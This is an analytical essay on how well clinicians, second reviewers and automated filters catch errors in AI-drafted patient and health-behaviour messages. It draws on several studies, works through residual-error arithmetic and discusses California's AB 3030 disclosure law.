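Biro and colleagues published the experiment in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 practising physicians from 13 clinics of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician read 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies as needed before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

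- A typo in the name of a medicine.
- Out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A generic reply about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts.

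Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A recorded edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the message's content.

Afterwards, 19 of the 20 participants said the drafts were helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe. Reviewers who miss an error have no reason to doubt the draft, so a programme can't use their confidence to estimate how many errors got through.

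The experiment covered one health system and only four errors. If the 80 readings of faulty drafts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 23% to 44%. But every physician read the same four errors, and other errors might be much easier or harder to spot. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient could come to harm, although knowing that researchers would examine their work may have made them more careful.

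One-way texts can't repeat the mistakes about the clot and the ketoacidosis, because they don't answer anyone's symptoms. But a health-behaviour message could easily contain a misspelt medicine or outdated guidance, and the physicians were not much better at catching those. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro and colleagues' physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A 160-character text may be easier to check than a full reply, because fewer words surround an error, but nobody seems to have tested this.

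*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with an LLM called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that leaves out any they failed to notice. The paper concludes that doctors overseeing the model identified most hallucinations, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination.

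In the bladder-cancer study by Diao and colleagues, the figures after review are even better, with 100% of warning signs recognised and 0% unsafe reassurance, but the researchers "set" them to these values because nurses had corrected or withheld the unsafe drafts. They do not report checking the final text again, so the figures assume that the nurses missed nothing.

### Reviewers flag different faults

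Specialists who read the same text often disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 UK National Health Service guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read. Three intensive care pharmacists independently compared 153 subsections with the originals, looking for omissions, additions and changes of meaning that mattered clinically.

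| Fault | Flagged by one pharmacist | Flagged by two | Flagged by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Change of meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 36 | 11 | 8 |

Only one pharmacist flagged 36 of the 55 faults, or 65%. On average, each pharmacist flagged about half of the 55.

Some single flags may reflect differences of opinion, for example about whether the new wording made a side effect sound probable instead of possible. Others marked plain errors, such as GPT-4 changing "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The three pharmacists never all flagged the same change of meaning, so at least one seems to have missed this error, even with the original to compare. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, take the single flags as a sign that many of the faults were subtle. They add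 that GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and that newer systems are better at preserving content. A better model would leave reviewers fewer faults to find, but those could be just as hard to see.

Jones and colleagues also report high agreement between the pharmacists, with scores of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This is compatible with the table because most subsections had no fault, and the pharmacists agreed in leaving those alone.

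The overlaps allow a rough estimate of what all three missed. Suppose that the pharmacists worked independently and that each had the same chance *d* of spotting any given fault. All three then miss a fault with probability (1 − *d*)³, and the average number of flags on a fault that somebody found is

3*d* / (1 − (1 − *d*)³)

The pharmacists made 82 flags on 55 faults, an average of 1.49 flags per fault. Solving for *d* gives about 38%, which implies that they all missed roughly 17 more faults. The true number would be higher if some faults were harder to spot than others, and lower if some of the faults flagged only once were false alarms.

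The two nurses who read each draft for Diao and colleagues put 140 of the 188 drafts (74.5%) in the same category on their first reading. They agreed on 89.3% of the general education drafts but on only 55.6% of the explanations of biomarkers. If two people assigned the categories at random, in the proportions of the final verdicts, they would agree on about half of all the drafts, so 74.5% is less impressive than it sounds. Even when the nurses chose the same category, such as a major edit, they may have had different reasons. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* reports low agreement among raters even on which answers contained hallucinations, or made-up statements.

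A single reviewer will therefore catch only the faults that they notice and consider important. Any one of the three pharmacists found on average 50% of the known faults, and any two found 78% between them. Adding a second reviewer doubles the reading, and the gain depends on whether that person judges the text without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and on what they know. Two doctors, for example, may both overlook that a message fails to apply the behaviour change technique it was meant to use.

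The answer keys that researchers use to test review have the same problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* tested error-checking software against one physician's labels on 100 drafts. The physician found errors in 57 of them, though another physician might have marked different ones. The sample deliberately included many drafts that the software had flagged.

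### Why reviewers lean on the draft

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A reviewer can make either mistake, by approving a false statement or by not noticing that a warning is missing.

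*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

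Wrong advice from an AI can make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals whose accuracy dropped significantly below its baseline when the AI was wrong. The same paper reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help. This is especially concerning for live messages that mention facts about the recipient, because a reviewer who would have to look up each fact may trust the draft instead.

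An early study suggests that drafts influence clinicians' writing in a similar way. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered simulated messages from cancer patients in 2023, first by writing their own replies and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. They judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Of the 100 drafts, 56 had two assessors, so the 11 assessments cover between six and 11 drafts. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was.

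The 7.1% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but how the oncologists edited the drafts may stay relevant for longer. The replies they wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The content of the edited drafts was also much closer to the model's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment of the patient when they should have been using the model to express their own. The paper does not report how many harmful passages remained after editing.

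Working from drafts also raised the oncologists' agreement on the clinical content of their replies from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This consistency is good when the draft is right, but reviewers who start from the same draft can also share its mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a message is sound than agreement between reviewers who worked alone.

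Reviewers may also become less alert when faults are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened to their physicians, because most of the drafts were sound. They did not test this, which would require hiding the same errors among 20 messages for one group of reviewers and among 500 for another. Faults were common in both experiments, affecting 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts and 30% of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. If only 2% of a programme's messages were faulty, a reviewer reading 30 at a sitting would see no faults in more than half of the sittings. If alertness does fall as faults become rarer, the detection rate in such a programme could be well below one in three.

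### How many faults get through

The residual error rate depends on how often messages are faulty and how often reviewers notice:

residual error rate = fault rate × (1 − detection rate)

The amount of reading behind each success depends on the same two numbers:

messages read per fault caught = 1 / (fault rate × detection rate)

Suppose that 2% of messages are faulty and that reviewers catch 30% of those, slightly less than in the physician experiment. Of 1,000 messages, 20 are faulty. Reviewers catch six, and the other 14 are sent. Review lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.4%, and reviewers read about 167 messages for each fault they catch.

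| Fault rate | Detection rate | Residual error rate | Messages read per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7% | 33 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 11 |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 167 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 83 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 56 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 0.14% | 1,667 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.02% | 556 |

Without review, a model with a fault rate of 0.2% would send out the same share of faulty messages as a model with a fault rate of 2% whose reviewers catch 90% of the faults. Each fault would also cost more to find in the better model's messages, because reviewers would have to read ten times as many to find one.

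Over a long programme, review that catches 30% of faulty messages protects few patients completely. If each of the roughly 156 messages that a heart patient received in Huo and colleagues' study had an independent 2% chance of a fault, 96% of patients would receive at least one faulty message without review, and 89% would with it. If review caught 90% of faulty messages, the share would fall to 27%.

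At a minute per message and the Australian cancer programme's staff costs, reading 167 messages to catch one fault would cost about A$122.

These formulas leave out false alarms. The tobacco specialists in Calle and colleagues' study held back 29% of ChatGPT's messages. Holding back 29% at random would catch about 29% of the faults, so a detection rate of 30% would not show that the specialists could tell good messages from bad. A test with planted errors should therefore also count how many sound messages the reviewers reject or change.

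The formulas also hold only if every correction is right and adds no new fault. Sharma and colleagues found that this depends on how people edit. When the eye doctors in their study told the model what to change, doing so took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. Someone has to reread the corrected message, which takes more time.

### Is weak review better than none?

If nothing else changes, catching 30% of the faults is better than catching none, because 14 faulty messages per 1,000 do less harm than 20. In a real clinic, any of the five physicians who caught the ketoacidosis might have saved a child's life.

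Review would prevent more than 30% of the harm if people caught the worst faults most reliably. Biro and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, probably the most dangerous, and at most seven caught each of the others. Four errors are too few to be sure, but a team shouldn't assume that reviewers will notice serious faults more easily.

A team that relies on review might choose a cheaper model or let it write about riskier subjects, and either choice could raise the fault rate. If review catches 30% of faulty messages, its benefit disappears once the fault rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. For example, if the fault rate rose from 2% to 2.9%, recipients would get slightly more faulty messages with review than they had without it. The label "expert-reviewed" may also lead recipients to question a message less.

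The reply is most convincing for a message bank. If 2% of messages are faulty, a nine-hour review of a 550-message bank would remove about three of the 11 faulty ones, each of which might otherwise go out repeatedly. If an LLM had written the Australian programme's messages live, checking them would have taken 158 hours and caught about 57 of 190 faults, each affecting one person. That may still be worthwhile when a mistake could put someone in hospital, but it is hard to justify for reminders to take the stairs.

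### Faults that the text doesn't show

Some messages are unsafe only for certain recipients, and a reviewer who sees nothing but the text can't identify them. The advice in these invented examples is ordinary:

| Message | Who it could harm |
|---|---|
| "Add a big helping of spinach to dinner every night this week." | Someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner that the vitamin K in spinach counteracts |
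| "Try a brisk walk before breakfast." | Someone on insulin, whose blood sugar may drop too low |
| "Drink two extra glasses of water today." | Someone with heart failure whose doctor has limited their fluids |
| "Write down every calorie you eat." | Someone with a history of an eating disorder |

*Black Box Warning* describes how, in 2023, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorder Association, a US charity, encouraged dieting in people with histories of disordered eating. Similar advice might have passed review in a weight-loss programme.

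Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much such details matter. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another LLM then rated the safety of each answer, once for a generic user and once for a specific invented person. For highly vulnerable people, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including up to five facts about the person in the question improved the models' answers, but only to almost 4 for the most vulnerable people.

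Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM judge scored 5,657 health conversations in which the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, once with that history and once without it. The judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that looked safe on their own as high-risk for the user when the history was included. Ratings changed most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, the category closest to health-behaviour messages, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country.

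These percentages probably don't apply to short motivational texts, because ChatGPT was answering personal questions and the researchers scored each conversation by its worst message. No clinician checked the ratings in either study, and a judge that receives a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to flag danger. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and Robinson and colleagues' panel of human experts made the same kind of judgement when it attached pregnancy warnings to exercise texts.

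Even a perfect reviewer can miss unsafe messages when details about the recipient are missing. By Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figures, about 30% to 45% of the conversations that were high-risk in context looked safe without it. If the same were true of health-behaviour messages, a reviewer without the recipient's details could catch at most 55% to 70% of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who noticed only 30% of these detectable messages would catch about a fifth of all the unsafe ones. Conditions attached to messages in a bank, such as "not for people on insulin", help only if the software has a record of who is on insulin.

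## What can be done when there are too many messages to read?

An LLM that writes a new message for every person every day soon produces more text than most teams have time to check. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* (Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with 304 US adults recovering from alcohol use disorder, due to start enrolling in December 2025. GPT-4o writes each person one message a night for 16 weeks, or up to 34,048 messages in total. If each message took a minute to read, reading them all once would take about 567 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. The protocol does not describe anyone reading the messages before they go out.

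The work looks more manageable when spread over the whole trial. The researchers plan to recruit for about three years, so on an average night about 28 people would be due a message, and a reviewer would need about half an hour. At the Australian cancer programme's staff costs, the full 567 hours of review would cost about A$25,000. By comparison, the trial's participants may receive up to about US$500 each, or US$152,000 in total. A clinician would cost more per hour than the Australian staff, but a funded trial could probably afford one.

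The harder problem is that someone would have to be on duty for about 1,200 evenings in a row, because participants answer a short survey at 5 PM, with a reminder at 7 PM, and the message goes out at 5 AM. A reviewer as observant as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study would still miss about two-thirds of the faulty messages.

Other services produce too much to read. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. At five minutes per conversation, reading them all would take 12 clinicians eight hours every day.

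### How other trials of live messages handled safety

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* describes a 30-day trial that combined an LLM with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those that people rate well. The options were four types of message: prompts to monitor activity, descriptions of the benefits of exercise, warnings about the drawbacks of inactivity, and comparisons with other people. Each day, participants rated their state of mind, wrote a few words about their situation and received one message. Chance determined whether they got a fixed template or a message written by GPT-4 Turbo, and whether the bandit influenced the type. The 54 active participants rated 941 messages, including 569 written by the model.

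The only safeguards the paper describes are instructions in the prompt to keep to physical activity, make no assumptions that the data did not support, and avoid harmful or impolite language. The paper describes no check on whether the model followed these instructions and gives no count of harmful messages. Participants rated how acceptable each message was, but a low score could mean either that a message was dull or that it was unsafe.

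The messages may have had an unwelcome effect. Among the 28 people who completed surveys before and after the trial, agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. The change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the second survey fell during final exams. Every participant also received both template and LLM-written messages, so the result can't be attributed to the LLM.

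*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* reports a 2026 field study that uses data from the same trial. The 54 participants and the average ratings are the same, so the two papers are one piece of evidence about safety. It adds interviews with nine participants, some of whom had written to the system about anxiety, overwork or the death of a relative. One felt comfortable doing so because "it is not an actual person". A programme in which staff review messages before delivery would have to tell participants that staff may read what they write, and they might then write less.

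Stanford University has planned a smaller study, described in *LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts*, MedPath's copy of the registry entry. Fifty people would receive a daily text for 14 days, either personalised by an LLM or generic. Participants must be healthy enough to exercise, which offers some protection. The entry does not mention any check on the messages, and its only listed outcome is physical activity. Registry entries are brief, so the full protocol may include more.

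The most thorough safety work came from another Stanford team. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise app for four weeks with 54 people, 26 of whom had the version with an LLM. The LLM powered a chatbot coach and wrote notifications every morning, every evening and after each planned activity. Before the trial, the team interviewed four people with experience in clinical psychology, health coaching or testing AI for harm. They used the interviews to define five kinds of harm and built a filter for each.

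| Trial | People receiving LLM-written messages | LLM-written messages | Main safeguard described | Time to read them at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyant and colleagues | 304 | Up to 34,048 | Limited inputs and a table of recommendations | 567 hours |
| *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging* | 54 | 569 rated | Instructions in the prompt | 9.5 hours |
| Stanford's planned text study | 50 | Fewer than 700 | Participants must be healthy enough to exercise | Less than 12 hours |
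| Jörke and colleagues | 26 | At least 1,456 notifications, plus chat | Filters and automatic rewriting | 24 hours, plus chat |

None of the completed trials seems to have published a count of harmful messages among those it sent, so the rate of harm is unknown. In the three smaller trials, an expert could read the daily messages afterwards in one to three working days. This would be too late to protect the people who received them, but it would provide an estimate of the rate. If an expert read the 569 messages from the bandit trial and found no fault, the true fault rate would probably be below about 0.5%, assuming the expert missed none.

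### Giving the model less freedom

Wyant and colleagues limit what can go wrong by deciding most of the content before the LLM writes anything. A separate statistical model uses the participant's survey answers and location data to predict the chance of a lapse (a return to drinking) in the next day and to identify what is driving the risk, such as craving or stress. A table based on clinical expertise then matches the level and cause of the risk to activities from established treatments. For someone with a strong craving but a low overall risk, for example, the table might suggest a guided exercise in riding out the urge.

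The LLM puts this into words. It receives at most four facts about the participant: the level of risk (low, moderate or high), whether the risk is rising or falling, one cause, and the preferred style and tone. It is never given the participant's name, location or own words. The message may leave out the risk, the cause or the recommendation, depending on which of 16 groups the participant is in.

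This arrangement should prevent much bad advice, because the model doesn't have to invent a treatment. It also protects privacy. But the model can still misstate the information it is given. One of the available tones is "normalizing", and a message written to make setbacks feel normal could make a drink sound acceptable to someone trying to abstain.

Because its inputs are limited, the model also cannot account for anything that would make ordinary advice unsafe. The trial does not exclude people with other medical or psychiatric conditions, and the four facts do not include those conditions. If the prediction is wrong, the LLM would still write "low risk" to someone in danger. Even when the prediction is sound, "low risk" covers probabilities of up to 5%, so as many as one in 20 such messages could precede a lapse. A reviewer who saw only the text could not tell which messages those were.

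Limited inputs also make the number of possible situations finite, so a team could write the messages in advance, though the protocol does not do this. Three levels of risk, three trends, seven causes (about as many as the protocol lists) and 12 pairings of style and tone make 756 combinations. A bank with three messages for each would hold 2,268 messages, which an expert could read in 38 hours instead of 567. Participants would lose little personalisation, because the live model receives no other information about them. They might see some messages more than once, but the team could add to the bank for more variety.

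In the bandit trial, participants gave the approved templates average ratings of 2.62 to 2.76 out of 5, and the LLM's messages 3.79 to 3.89. The gap may partly reflect repetition and length rather than a dislike of approved messages. There was only one template for each type of message, so people saw the same four texts for weeks. The templates were also much shorter than the LLM's messages, which may have made them seem less personal. A bank of several hundred approved messages could do much better than a bank of four.

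Participants also disliked the templates because they had just written about their day. One who wrote a whole paragraph was told to record the minutes walked, and another complained of having written a long message "for like nothing". Asking people to describe their troubles, unlike asking only for a step count, creates an expectation that a bank of templates can't meet.

Messages with better ratings may not lead to more exercise. In the trial by Jörke and colleagues, the comparison group had no chatbot and received notifications built from templates. The share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 41% to 71% in that group and from 31% to 74% in the LLM group. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, and the LLM group reported larger improvements in their attitudes to exercise. Still, a team may not need to generate messages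 live to change behaviour.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that a message is true. One of the four templates warned that skipping a 30-minute walk today increases the risk of "long-term heart health problems", which overstates the effect of one missed walk. Another told people that many others in their group were meeting their walking goals, but the inputs listed for the system do not include other people's step counts, so it had no data to support the claim. An expert can correct such a sentence once in a message bank, but if nobody does, the software will keep sending it.

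The prompt is another short text that experts can review in advance, and a mistake in it can affect every message. One prompt in the bandit trial gave the model earlier messages, describing them in one place as the user's own history and in another as messages sent to "different users". A careful reader could have found the contradiction in a few minutes.

### Filters and second models

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. An exercise programme could block every message that names a medicine or a dose, since it has no need to send one. Such rules are cheap to run and predictable, but they don't account for a message's meaning. The smoking study's filter, for example, let through advice to start smoking in the morning. A rule about medicines would also pass "Try a brisk walk before breakfast", which could be unsafe for someone who takes insulin.

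A second LLM can judge a message's meaning. Bloom uses five filters, each a prompt with examples, to check for risk of injury, harm to body image or eating, harm to mental health, motivation through guilt, and inaccurate or out-of-scope advice. If any filter flags a message, another prompt rewrites it before the user sees it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a human reviewer.

To test the filters, Jörke and colleagues asked ten outside researchers to write ten examples each, half of them harmful. They later decided that seven examples labelled safe were harmful. With the corrected labels, the filters caught 97% of the harmful messages, and 90% of the messages they flagged were harmful.

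These figures are excellent and far better than the one in three errors that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests are not comparable. The physicians looked for a few errors among mostly sound drafts, while more than half of the filter's examples were harmful and were written to fit categories the filter already covered. The filter's test also included only 57 harmful examples, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 88% to 99%.

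In real use, most flagged messages would probably be harmless. The figures imply that the filters flagged about 14% of the safe examples. Five filters check each message, and each can raise a false alarm. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 live messages are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful messages | 19 | 1 |
| 980 safe messages | 140 | 840 |

Only about one flagged message in eight would be harmful. That proportion would be higher if everyday messages caused fewer false alarms than the test examples, some of which were deliberately difficult. False alarms are a problem because the rewriting makes messages more cautious. One Bloom user complained that any mention of feeling unwell led to advice to see a doctor, and another felt that the app was discouraging them from exercising.

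Jörke and colleagues also tested the rewriting by passing all the harmful examples through it. The same filters then flagged only 0.18% of the results in the corrected test set as still harmful. Any kind of harm that the filters can't detect would count as removed even if the rewriting had left it untouched, so people would have to read the rewritten messages to establish the actual rate of remaining harm. Jörke and colleagues describe the filters as reducing risk, not eliminating it.

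A health-behaviour programme doesn't have to send any particular message, so it has a safer option than rewriting. When a filter flags a live message, the software could discard it and send one from a bank of approved messages. In the example above, 159 people would receive a less personal text, and 19 of the 20 harmful messages would never go out. No one would need to read any messages that night. The remaining risks would be harms that the filter's designers did not think of and harms that depend on facts about the recipient that neither model has.

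### Reading a sample

Reading a random tenth of the messages before delivery prevents at most a tenth of the harm. If the reviewer catches 30% of the faults in that tenth, the figure drops to 3%. Reading a sample is more useful for finding recurring faults and correcting their cause.

The chance of finding a recurring fault depends on the share *f* of messages that have it, the chance *d* that the reviewer notices it in any one message, and the number *n* of messages in the sample. The chance of noticing it at least once is

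1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of messages and a reviewer spots it in 30% of the messages that have it, a sample of 300 gives a 59% chance of finding it, and a sample of 1,000 gives a 95% chance. In the alcohol trial, reading 1,000 messages would take about 17 hours. The team should review the sample in a pilot, because changing the prompt halfway through a trial would change the treatment being tested.

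Scult and colleagues describe two problems that clinicians found by reading some of Grow Therapy's conversations. Correcting individual conversations would not have solved either one. The system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services when they didn't need them, so the company adjusted the threshold. The coach was also too quick to take the client's side in quarrels. The team traced this to how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, which let it gradually adopt the client's view, so they reduced that amount. They report that later checks confirmed both improvements.

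Some faults are visible only across many messages. In the bandit trial, when the LLM chose the type of message itself, it chose the benefits of exercise 60–70% of the time. Each message could have been good, so a reviewer approving them one at a time would have had no reason to object. Counting the messages of each type would have revealed the pattern.

Reviewing a sample is least reliable for catching rare, serious mistakes. If one message in 10,000 could put someone in hospital, the alcohol trial would send about three such messages, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

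### Sending only flagged cases to a person

Grow Therapy uses two models besides the coach. During a conversation, a safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If it finds a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and notifies the client's therapist. Later, another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians more often read conversations with low scores, safety alerts or unusual length, but they also read a random sample of unflagged ones.

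The safety model would be of little use for one-way texts because it checks the client's messages for danger, and a client who only receives texts sends none. According to the published design, it does not check the coach's answer before the client sees it, so a bad answer to a harmless question would be discovered only afterwards, if at all.

Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in the others. That makes a reviewer's time more productive, but it doesn't show how many poor conversations the model missed. The answer depends on what share *s* of conversations it flags, which they do not give. If poor conversations are four times as common in the flagged group, that group contains this share of them:

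4*s* / (1 + 3*s*)

| Conversations flagged | Poor conversations among them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |

If the model flags a tenth of the conversations, more than two-thirds of the poor ones are left among the unflagged conversations, most of which clinicians don't read. The random sample could provide the actual figure, and publishing it would be the most useful thing the company could add.

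At a 2% rate of harm, Bloom's benchmark figures imply that harmful messages would be more than 100 times as common among flagged messages as among the rest. Grow Therapy's ratio in practice was only four, but its target was "lower quality", which is vaguer than "harmful" and which clinicians often disagree about. The gap therefore doesn't prove that Bloom's filters would do worse in the field. Still, a team should check some unflagged messages from its own programme before relying on a benchmark figure.

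Selection can still save a lot of reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, a reviewer who reads them all and notices 30% of the harmful ones catches six. An equally observant reviewer who reads only the 159 messages the filter flagged also catches about six, with about a sixth of the reading. The second reviewer might even stay more alert, because one in eight of the flagged messages is harmful, compared with one in 50 overall.

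### Should a person read every message?

Timothy Burdick, the Dartmouth family physician, does not expect a portal ever to answer a patient "without a clinician editing it first". He told Today's Hospitalist, in *Writing patient messages with AI*, that better models will make this editing quicker and less tiring. His colleague Sarah Masud Preum warned in the same article that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". These views are compatible, because if a clinician must always edit the draft, its quality matters a great deal.

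Burdick was talking about replies to patients, where the case for reading every reply is strong because a patient may be describing the first signs of something serious and a clinician is already responsible for that patient.

Scult and colleagues argue that reading every message can make a service less safe. They cite research on vigilance that found even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This problem gets worse as AI systems improve, because errors become rarer. They add that people want support in the evenings and between appointments, when no clinician is available to approve it. They would rather have clinicians set the rules, investigate flagged cases and use what they find to improve the system.

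Scult and colleagues' account of human attention fits what happened to the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. But they did not compare selective checking with full review, and evidence that people are poor at reading everything does not show that a machine is better at choosing what they should read. They are also describing their own service. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. Full review also makes a named person responsible for each message, which brings the burden that Zhang and colleagues called the accountability paradox. Under selective checking, it is less clear who is responsible for a harmful message that no one was asked to read.

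The two sides are arguing about patients who write in and need a response. The case for selective checking is stronger for one-way texts about exercise or diet than in either side's setting, because the content is simpler and the software can replace a doubtful message with an approved one. That case weakens as the content gets riskier. For texts about changing a dose, or about drinking again after a period of abstinence, a fixed set of messages that specialists have read seems better than either live generation with filters or review by a tired person late at night.

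### What California's law requires

California's Assembly Bill 3030 already treats messages differently if a person has read them. National Law Review reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and tell the patient how to reach a human.

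Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Legislators added that exemption in June 2024, when they also limited the bill to clinical information, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The law appears not to have changed since it was enacted. The copy in the legal database Counsel Stack shows only the original 2024 enactment, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the same requirements as existing law in August 2026.

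Whether the law covers a lifestyle message depends on the sender and the content. Clinical information means information about a patient's health status, and excludes matters such as appointments and bills. A clinic's text saying "Your blood pressure was high this week, so try a walk after dinner" is probably covered, but "Try a walk after dinner" sent to everyone might not be, because it contains no information about anyone's health. The law doesn't seem to cover an app company or a university laboratory that is not one of the listed providers, whatever it writes. The alcohol trial's messages about the risk of a lapse do concern health status, but a university in Wisconsin is running the trial.

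The law lets a clinic label messages instead of reviewing them, which is far cheaper for live messages. The label's main drawback is the space it takes. "Written by AI. To reach a person, call 555-0100." uses 48 of the 160 characters in a text. Filters, second models and samples do not remove the need for a label, because a message is exempt only if a provider has read that message. Approving each message in a bank once would probably be enough, though the law's wording does not address that case.

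The exemption depends on who read the message, not how well they read it. A clinic may drop the label even if a hurried doctor missed an error in the message, and the patient then loses a reason to be careful. The clinic must still add the label if the reader was a behavioural scientist without a clinical licence, even one who noticed that the message failed to apply its intended technique and corrected it.
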